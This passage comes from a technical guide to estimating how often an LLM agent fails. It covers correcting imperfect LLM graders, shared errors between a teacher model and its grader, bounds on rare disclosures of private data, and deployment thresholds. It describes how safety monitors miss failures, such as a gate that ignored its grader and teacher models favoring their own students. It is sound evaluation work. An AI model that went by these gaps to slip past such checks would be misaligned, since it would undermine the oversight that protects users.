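Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978, and it works equally well for graders. Let s be the grader's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The grader flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the correct runs, so the flagged share of all runs is

p = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ × (s − f), and therefore

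θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a model flags 1.1% of the example agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Then θ is 0.6 / 59.5, or 1.01%. If the false-positive rate is really 0.8%, θ is 0.3 / 59.2, or 0.51%. Three more false alarms per 1,000 correct runs roughly halve the estimate. Raising the sensitivity from 60% to 70% only lowers it from 1.01% to 0.86%.

Each week, the grader catches 6,000 of the 10,000 failures and wrongly flags about 4,950 of the 990,000 correct runs. Because correct runs outnumber failures 99 to 1, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate f shifts the estimate 99 times as far as the same error in the sensitivity s. The two errors would have equal effects only if half of all runs failed.

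### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

The developer has to estimate s and f from runs that people have also graded, known as the calibration set. Suppose people grade 2,000 random runs and find 20 failures, of which the model flagged 12. It also flagged 10 of the 1,980 correct runs. The model alone grades another 100,000 runs and flags 1.1% of them. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

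[Var(p) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f) + θ² × Var(s)] / (s − f)²

where each variance on the top line is that of an observed share, such as f(1 − f)/1,980. The standard error comes to 0.33 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Uncertainty about f accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, and the flagged share accounts for only 3%. Having the model grade a million runs would barely narrow the interval.

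With counts as small as 10 and 12, resampling is safer than the formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) redraws the calibration and model-graded runs at random many times and recalculates the estimate each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If either sample overrepresents risky runs, the developer also has to apply the sampling weights.

The 2,000 human labels alone give an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.22 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate from 100,000 model labels.

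### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the model's labels only to adjust them. The version called PPI++ estimates θ as

human failure rate + λ × (flagged share in the model-only runs − flagged share in the human-graded runs)

Suppose people find failures in 1.0% of the 2,000 runs they grade. The model flags 1.3% of those runs but only 1.1% of the other 100,000. The human-graded sample seems, by chance, to contain more suspicious runs than usual, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. With λ at 0.53, the estimate becomes 1.0% + 0.53 × (1.1% − 1.3%), or 0.89%.

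The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader model's labels. At 0, those labels have no effect, and at 1 the formula is the original version, PPI. When the grader has labeled far more runs than people have, the best λ is close to the failure rate among the runs it flagged minus the failure rate among the rest. For the example agent, these rates are 55% and 0.4%. If the grader is no better than chance, the best λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

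Chen, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that for large samples PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen when both use the same random calibration set, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. On human preferences between chatbots, with only about 40 to 50 human labels, the 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless.

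Their simulations covered rates from 10% to 90%, not 1%. Applying their variance formulas to the example agent, with 2,000 human labels and 100,000 model labels, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Method | Sensitivity 60%, false-positive rate 0.5% | Sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| PPI | 0.21 | 0.10 |
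| PPI++ | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With the weaker grader, PPI++ makes an estimate from 2,000 human labels as precise as one from about 2,900 human labels alone. With the better grader, the equivalent is about 9,700 labels, and the choice of method hardly matters.

### Calibration data from another release or task mix

Rogan-Gladen can be more precise when the developer reuses old calibration data. Suppose earlier audits produced human labels for 50,000 correct runs and 500 failures. If the grader's error rates haven't changed, Rogan-Gladen gives a standard error of 0.08 points for a new release without new human labels. PPI++ needs labels from the new release. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen when forced to use another model's labels.

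Reusing the correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same, but a new release can easily change them. If the new release writes more confident closing messages, the grader's sensitivity might drop from 60% to 40%. The true θ would still be 1%, but the grader would flag only 0.9% of runs. The old correction would turn this into an estimate of 0.66%, making it look as if the release had cut failures by a third.

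A change in the task mix has a similar effect. Suppose the grader's false-positive rate is 0.25% on messages and 1.5% on calendar edits, which averages about 0.5% in an ordinary week. In January, when calendar edits double to 40% of runs, θ rises to 1.5%, but the old correction gives 1.9%. Correcting each task's rate separately and then weighting the results by the operational profile removes this error.

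Fiedler found worse distortions when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a shared calibration set was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49). The grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better on Qwen's. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly placed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

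Fiedler recommends checking s − f, known as Youden's J, for each model before sharing a calibration set between models. A large difference in J is a clear warning against sharing, but sharing can also give wrong results without one. On mathematics questions, the difference was not statistically clear, yet the shared correction reported a gap of 8.9 points between two models that were practically tied.

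A grader that performs well overall may still make errors at different rates for different kinds of prompt. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one kind of prompt to 7 in 21 under another. Chance could explain much of that spread, and the reference labels came from another language model, not from people.

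Crayton also shows how imprecise separate calibration can be. With 48 labeled responses per prompt, a prompt-specific Rogan-Gladen correction gave an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between two prompts. An agent developer with 2,000 human labels would face the same problem when calibrating separately for calendar edits, because only 400 of the labels would cover them, and those would include only about 12 failures.

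### When only bounds on the grader's errors are available

A developer may be unable to say exactly how often the grader is wrong but still be confident that its error rates lie within certain limits. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into a method called constrained maximum likelihood. A human-graded run has four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

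- failed and flagged: θ × s
- failed and not flagged: θ × (1 − s)
- correct and flagged: (1 − θ) × f
- correct and not flagged: (1 − θ) × (1 − f)

A run graded only by the model is flagged with probability p, as in the Rogan-Gladen derivation. A computer searches for the values of θ, s and f that make all the observed labels most probable, keeping s and f within the limits.

The limits could come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the human labels, so this version still requires human labeling. With the example agent's 2,000 labels, their method would limit s to about 47% to 71% and f to about 0.37% to 0.75%. From these limits alone, the developer would know only that θ is between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

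In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error modestly, by up to about 9%. Fitting it separately to cases grouped by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The method helped most when human labels were scarce. If the limits exclude the true values, though, the estimate has a bias that more data will not remove. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on f causes most of this bias.

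### A gate that could not fail

None of these corrections help if the grader's verdicts are never counted. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) reports such a case, from a study of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Software generated the conversations in the study as test traffic, choosing a scenario, a language and five to nine user turns for each.

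A language model graded every conversation on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate operational gate passed or failed each conversation. People then read the transcripts. In one batch they confirmed nine recurring patterns of failure, and the gate had caught two of them (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

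The grader had noted many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote bug notes on 125. Of those notes, 114 described errors in the cart or in confirming an order, such as failing to place an order the customer had confirmed. The grading form had no category for such errors, so the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice." Even a correct category would not have changed which conversations failed the gate, because the gate did not use the quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

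When the flagged share is zero, Rogan-Gladen gives −f / (s − f), which is zero or negative however many failures there are. For a gate that ignores quality, the sensitivity s and false-positive rate f are also zero, so the formula becomes 0/0. A zero from this gate therefore gives no information about the quality of the conversations, whereas a zero from a grader with a known sensitivity would at least limit how high θ could be.

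Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a gate like this one would undercount failures three- to sixfold when it flags something. That figure is only an illustration, since it is based on the share of *patterns* caught, not the share of failed conversations caught, and on an assumed false-positive rate. The gate might also catch a larger share of defects in real use, because the generated traffic included many long, complicated orders, where the gate is weakest.

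Human annotators also missed defects. When two annotators independently labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. Every correction above treats the human labels as the truth, so if people overlook a fifth of the example agent's failures, PPI++ will converge on 0.8% instead of the true 1%. Having two people label each calibration run without seeing the model's grade reveals some of these misses.

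### When the grader shares the agent's errors

A distilled agent's teacher is an obvious choice of grader because it is more capable than the agent and already available, but it may accept mistakes that it would have made itself, since the agent learned by imitating it.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company.

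Teacher models also favor their own students when grading. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the teachers compare the students' answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini were the judges, each gave its own student a win rate 24% to 28% above the two judges' average. The bias almost disappeared when GPT-4o and Llama were the judges. In a separate test of different student sizes, the smallest students benefited most, which is a concern for agents small enough to run on phones. These judges chose the better of two answers rather than deciding whether a run had failed, so a teacher that prefers its student's style could still catch an error such as a wrong date.

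The study of teachers continuing their students' work gives some reason to think so. When the researchers asked the same teacher to point out errors instead, 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, however badly it had continued the work. These figures don't measure how many errors it missed.

None of these studies measured how often a teacher accepts its own student's failed agent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring this rate, because a grader can be accurate overall and still accept many failed runs. The developer can measure it by having people grade a random sample of the agent's runs. The sensitivity measured this way already reflects any errors the teacher shares with its student, so those errors make the failure-rate estimate less precise but don't bias it.

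The correction can be wrong if sensitivity is measured on errors other than the student's real mistakes, such as planted errors or another model's failures. Suppose the teacher catches 60% of those errors but only 30% of its student's real mistakes. It would flag 0.8% of the example agent's runs, and the correction would give a θ of 0.5%, half the true rate.

Switching to a grader from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of the false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

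e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If an agent and its grader have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% when they are not. Across 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under another method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity. A more accurate grader may therefore be a better choice than one less related to the agent. However, the models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, where shared errors could be more common.

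Evidence on adding a second grader is mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, three leading models shared only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Two graders that each erred at random on 20% of cases would share 11% of their combined errors, so the models' errors may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of grader tended to be wrong on the same cases, so combining them helped little.

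Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. One review by that model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Song also could not verify some of the records for the original model's reviews.

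A more promising remedy is to give the grader evidence that the agent did not use. If the agent messaged the wrong Anna from the contact list, a grader that sees only the same list may choose the same Anna. If the grader also sees that the user deleted the message a minute later, or that the recipient replied "wrong person?", it has reason to disagree with the agent, whichever model it uses.

The developer can also look for contradictions, for example by having a grader separately assess "the agent booked the day the user asked for" and "the agent booked a different day." Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims like these, of which exactly one was true. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, so the shared error can be counted without knowing the right answer. In their tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this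 method exposed 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. In the rest, at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

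## Showing that a rare failure is rare enough

An audit of 3,000 runs can estimate a failure rate near 1%, but it reveals little about the worst failures. About 100 of the example agent's million weekly runs send private information to the wrong person, so 3,000 random runs have only a 26% chance of including at least one. Suppose the developer wants to show that a new release does this in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, a tenth of the current rate.

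### The rule of three

Let θ now be the rate of these disclosures alone. If runs are independent, the chance that n of them contain no disclosure is (1 − θ)^n. After n clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound is the θ at which this chance equals 5%, since any higher rate would have made such a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. An audit of 3,000 clean runs gives a bound of 0.1%, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean runs.

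That assumes perfect grading. If the grader catches only 60% of disclosures, the chance that a run contains a disclosure and the grader flags it is 0.6θ, so the developer needs 500,000 runs without a confirmed flag. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, people would also have to check and dismiss about 2,500 false alarms. The 60% is uncertain too. If it was estimated from a test in which the grader caught 12 of 20 disclosures, the true rate could be as low as 39%, which would raise the requirement to about 770,000 runs.

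Releases that meet the limit often fail this test. One with half the permitted disclosure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a disclosure. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows one disclosure in 474,000 runs, or two in 630,000, but has to choose the plan before seeing the results.

The runs must also be independent. In the chemical-hazard experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, which put the upper end of the estimated failure rate at 3.6%. But those runs covered only nine chemicals, and counting chemicals instead of runs raised the upper end to 33.5%.

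A large fleet produces runs much faster than a developer can grade them. The example agent makes 300,000 runs in about two days. Grading them would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or almost two years at 3,000 runs a week. Counting ungraded runs as clean can make the calculated bound far too low. If the true rate were 100 disclosures per million runs and users reported 1% of them, 37% of weeks with a million runs would pass without a report. In such a week, a developer who treated all million runs as clean would calculate a bound of 3 in a million.

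### Lessons from aircraft and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli (1991) worked through the same arithmetic for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

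Redundancy does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli imagined three separately written programs that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million votes. The voted system fails about once in 100 million hours if the programs' errors are independent, but its probability of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour if they are not. Showing that the programs almost never fail together would take as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. The same applies to an agent whose actions a second model must approve.

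Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will last another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another thousand without failing. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more, unless they already had strong grounds for trusting the program.

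Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to match that rate at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing it. Crashes and injuries are common enough to test in a few million miles.

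The shortage of operating time matters much less for a phone agent. The example agent makes 52 million runs a year, enough to support a bound of 1 failure in 17 million runs if somebody graded them all. A far stricter bound, such as 1 in a billion, would take 58 years, and the release would change long before then.

The difficulty of checking results applies in full to agents, where the grader is the procedure for judging answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers had become more important.

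Kalra and Paddock also wanted evidence before the public relied on the cars, whereas fleet data come from agents people are already using. If the new release is no better than the old one, it will send private information to the wrong person about 30 times while the developer collects 300,000 runs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer who has other reasons to trust a release may be able to test less. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, and when the data contain no failures, the result depends heavily on its shape. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars that also handles tests with a few failures. Before testing, the assessor states:

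- a goal, ε, that the developers tried to reach, such as 1 disclosure in 1,000,000 runs
- the confidence, q, that the release has reached it, such as 90%
- a floor, the lowest rate that is realistically possible, such as 1 in 10,000,000

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that θ is at or below the limit p, here 1 in 100,000.

When every run is clean, that prior puts all its weight on two points. The 90% must lie between the floor and the goal. Clean runs favor low rates, so the 90% gains least if it all sits at the goal. The other 10% may lie anywhere above the goal. It does the most damage just above the limit, where it counts against the claim but is as hard as possible for clean runs to rule out. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

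q(1 − ε)^n / [q(1 − ε)^n + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n]

For the example agent, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence that the release meets the goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

In Zhao and colleagues' car example, 90% prior confidence that the car met a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million miles.

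### Does the prior carry the conclusion?

The conclusion in the last row of the table rests entirely on the prior. The conclusion in the 90% row still rests mostly on the prior, because a release exactly at the limit would get through 83,000 runs without a disclosure 44% of the time. Presenting that result as established by the field data would be misleading.

The method does have safeguards that an ordinary optimistic prior lacks. It never supports a bound below the stated goal, however many clean runs accumulate. A single disclosure would also raise the number of runs required from 83,000 to about 541,000, more than the 474,000 that the classical calculation requires, because the worst-case prior would then put the 90% at the floor, where even one failure would be very surprising.

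Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the least confidence that θ is below a limit is not the one that gives the highest average θ, and using one in place of the other makes the results too optimistic.

Justifying the 90% is harder. A good history can support it if the developer knows that all the earlier releases met the 1-in-1,000,000 goal and that the new release resembles them. Under a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten good releases. A simple safeguard outside the model, such as a rule that blocks any message to a person the user did not name, is a better basis because engineers can verify a few lines of ordinary code in ways that they can't verify a language model.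 Without evidence of this kind, the rule of three is the safer choice.

### What survives an update

A failure rate applies to only one release, so the count of runs without a failure restarts at zero after each update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that testers can rule out new faults only by running the changed program for a long time.

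Some evidence can carry over if the developer states how likely it is that the new release is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. Suppose the old release passed with 83,000 clean runs and 90% prior confidence. The new release then needs:

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Further clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 24,000 |
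| 80% | 218,000 |

If we are 80% confident that the new release is no worse than the old one, the new release needs more testing than the old one did, because the old release had stronger support for meeting the goal. More evidence about the old release can't remove the 20% doubt. Beyond a certain point, it increases the testing that the new release needs, because a record with no failures makes it more plausible that the old release was better.

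The developer can replace some of this belief with data by re-running stored tasks on both releases. Software gives each release the same requests, contacts and calendars, simulates the tools, and compares the results. Graders need to check only the tasks where the results differ in a way that matters.

Suppose the releases differ on 1,500 of 100,000 stored tasks. Only the new release failed on 60 of these, and only the old one failed on 90. The new release's overall failure rate is therefore lower by (90 − 60) / 100,000, or 0.03 percentage points. The standard error is roughly √(90 + 60) / 100,000, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.006 to 0.054 points. Two separate random audits would need about 1.3 million graded runs each to measure the difference as precisely.

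The same comparison can also bound the new release's disclosure rate. If the new release never disclosed anything on a task that the old one handled safely, the rule of three limits such new disclosures to 3 in 100,000 tasks. Adding the earlier bound of 1 in 100,000 for the old release limits the new release's total rate to 4 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The stored tasks must still resemble what users ask for, and the simulated tools must behave like the real ones. Comparing only calendars and sent messages would also miss false statements the new release makes to the user.

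### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary 95% bound is valid for a test whose length the developer fixed in advance. In practice, developers watch the results come in. Suppose the limit and the true rate are both 1 in 100,000, and the developer recalculates the bound after every run, planning to stop and announce success once the bound falls to the limit. The release could pass at 300,000 runs with no disclosures, at 474,000 with one, at 630,000 with two or at 775,000 with three. Each check alone has a 5% chance of passing such a release, but the chance of passing at least one of the four is about 11%, and it keeps rising if the developer continues testing.

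A confidence sequence fixes this problem. It is a series of bounds, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them are correct. The developer can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

The developer can bound the disclosure rate with the imaginary bets that Li and colleagues used to limit new kinds of failure, counting disclosures instead. The money grows with each run without a disclosure and shrinks with each disclosure. Once the money reaches 20 times its starting amount, the developer can rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Ville's inequality guarantees that confidence however often the developer checks.

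The size of the bet, s, determines how far each failure sets the test back. At s = 1, about 300,000 clean runs are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, as with the rule of three, but one disclosure loses nearly all the money. At s = 0.8, the test takes about 374,000 clean runs, and each disclosure adds about 201,000 more. Being able to check the results at any time therefore takes about 25% more runs than the rule of three when there are no failures.

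The guarantee covers one release under stable conditions. It does not correct for drift in the grader's sensitivity or changes in the mix of tasks. Each release also has its own 5% chance of a wrong bound, so a developer who tests 20 unacceptable releases would pass up to one of them on average.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

All these methods need far more runs than a test set usually contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to extrapolate from small test sets instead. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would misbehave, either from the model's token scores or by sampling many answers. A request can have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a failure even if it causes none in the test.

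The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Extending the line gives the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the example agent's requests each have at least a 0.01% chance of causing a disclosure, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 0.1% chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the riskiest 1 in 100,000 requests each have at least about a 2% chance of causing a disclosure.

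Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. These forecasts can't replace an upper confidence bound, which should be too low at most 5% of the time.

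The tests also drew both sets of requests from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the method can fail even then. The line may bend beyond the test data, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An agent developer could easily have the same problem. If only a few users have two contacts called Anna who work at the same company, 1,000 test requests may include none from those users.

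Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its riskiest cases follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. The training still needs examples of the rare cases, or a way to generate them.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its estimates for the requests in a test set could accurately predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests. To measure the underlying probabilities with fewer answers, the method alters the model's internal activity so that the model misbehaves more often, then reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

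Their results also show that trying each request only once can greatly understate the risk. One 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once using its most likely words. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless rewording could also change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one phrasing of "send this to Anna" may not hold for another.

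## Setting and enforcing a deployment threshold

Deciding whether the agent should stay on users' phones requires a limit on the failure rate, chosen before the results come in, and a rule for comparing the developer's estimate with that limit. Each severity class has its own failure rate and needs its own limit.

### Comparing the bound with the limit

Suppose the developer allows reversible errors, such as a wrong date that the user can correct, in at most 1% of runs. The audit of 3,000 runs found 30 failures. The point estimate of 1.0% equals the limit, but the 95% interval runs from 0.70% to 1.42%, so the true rate could easily be too high and the release does not pass. A one-sided 95% upper bound, the kind the rule of three gives, would be 1.35% and lead to the same decision.

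The audit hasn't shown that the release exceeds the limit either. If the whole interval were above 1%, the developer should withdraw the release. Because the interval includes 1%, the developer should keep the release at its current level of deployment and grade more runs, using a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks of the results.

Testing the upper bound puts a heavy burden of proof on the developer. A release passes only if graders find at most 19 failures in 3,000 graded runs, or at most 98 in 12,000.

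| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 3,000 runs | Chance of passing with 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.8% | 18% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 88% | Almost 100% |

A developer therefore has to aim for a failure rate well below the limit or run a larger audit. Comparing the point estimate with the limit would require a smaller audit, but a release that failed on 1.2% of runs would then pass about 18% of the time.

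Phones whose owners declined to share data add uncertainty beyond sampling error. The developer should state the allowance for this uncertainty separately, because it is based on judgment and more grading won't reduce it.

### Where the limit comes from

One way to choose a limit is to ask what a failure costs. Suppose a successful run saves the user time worth $0.10, and a reversible error costs $5 to notice and put right. These figures are invented, like the agent. If v is the value of a success and c the cost of a failure, the agent breaks even when (1 − θ) × v = θ × c, which gives

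θ = v / (v + c)

For reversible errors, the break-even rate is about 2%. At a limit of 1%, the user still gains about $0.05 per run. If sending private information to the wrong person costs $2,000, the break-even rate for these disclosures is 1 in 20,000 runs. The example agent currently makes one such disclosure in every 10,000 runs, which costs an average of $0.20 per run. That is twice the value of a successful run, so on these figures the agent does more harm than good even if it makes no other mistakes.

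The number of runs matters when the aim is to limit total harm. If B is the largest acceptable loss per week and N is the number of runs, the limit is

θ ≤ B / (N × c)

With 1,000,000 runs a week, a $50,000 budget for reversible errors limits them to 1% of runs. A $20,000 budget for disclosures allows ten a week, or 1 in 100,000 runs. If the fleet grew tenfold and the budgets stayed the same, the limits would fall to 0.1% and 1 in 1,000,000.

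Whether the budgets should stay the same as more people use the agent depends on who is harmed. A user who gets a wrong calendar entry also gets the agent's benefits, and their risk doesn't depend on how many other people use it, so a limit on the failure rate protects them. A friend whose medical news the agent passes on may never have used it, and the friend's risk rises as more phones run it. A fixed budget is therefore the better starting point for harm to people other than the user.

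The $2,000 is the weakest number in this calculation. If a disclosure costs $20,000 instead, the same budget allows only one a week. A developer who publishes a limit should also publish the assumed cost, so that others can dispute it.

### Confirming irreversible actions

Instead of proving that the agent rarely makes an irreversible mistake, a developer can have the user approve irreversible actions first. Users would have to catch 90% of disclosures at the confirmation screen to reduce the rate from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 100,000. That would be hard, since participants in user studies often missed agents' errors. If users caught only half, the rate would be 1 in 20,000.

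People also learn to tap "yes" when they get too many requests for approval. The example agent sends 800,000 messages a week. At three seconds each, approving all of them would take users 667 hours. If the software asked only about the 5% that seem to contain private information, the total would be 33 hours, but it wouldn't ask about private messages it failed to recognize.

A developer can measure how well the screen works by occasionally showing consenting users a deliberately wrong recipient and never sending the message, whatever they tap. If 29 randomly chosen users each see one such screen and all of them object, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 90% of users would object. With one miss, the same conclusion requires 46 users in total. Users who know they may be tested probably pay more attention than usual, so the result is likely to be optimistic.

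Two other safeguards don't rely on the user's attention at the moment of sending. A short delay before the message leaves the phone makes some otherwise irreversible errors reversible. Ordinary code can also block messages to anyone the user did not name, though it can't distinguish between two contacts named Anna.

### Widening a release in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can harm while the developer collects evidence. The developer sends the new version to a small share of phones first, then to more, while the rest keep the old one.

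| Stage | Phones | Runs per week | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored tasks | None | None | Whether the new release does worse than the old one on known tasks |
| 1% of phones | 1,000 | 10,000 | Whether the failure rate is far too high; unexpected kinds of failure |
| 10% of phones | 10,000 | 100,000 | Whether reversible errors are below 1% |
| All phones | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Faults that build up slowly; failure rates for smaller groups |

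In the 1% stage, graders might check one run from each of the 1,000 phones. If 50 runs fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 3.8% to 6.5%, and the developer should withdraw the release. If only five fail, the upper end is still 1.2%, so even a good release is unlikely to meet the 1% limit with so few runs. The developer could therefore use a looser rule at this stage and widen the release if the upper end is below 2%, which allows up to 11 failures. In the 10% stage, the release must meet the full 1% limit, which allows at most 19 failures in 3,000 runs from different phones.

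Disclosures need a separate rule. At the limit of 1 in 100,000, the 1% stage should produce one every ten weeks. One confirmed disclosure is reason to hold the release and investigate. Two in the same week are reason to withdraw it, because at the limit that would happen by chance in about one week in 200. A week without any is weak evidence that the release meets the limit, because even at the old rate of 1 in 10,000 it would happen 37% of the time. Showing that the limit holds would take 300,000 clean runs, or three weeks in the 10% stage with every run graded. People could not grade that many, so before the full release the developer has to rely on an automatic grader with a known sensitivity or on safeguards such as the confirmation screen.

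User reports should count toward withdrawing a release, but a lack of reports should not count toward widening it. Two confirmed complaints about disclosures are evidence of failures however they reached the developer, while a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody noticed the failures.

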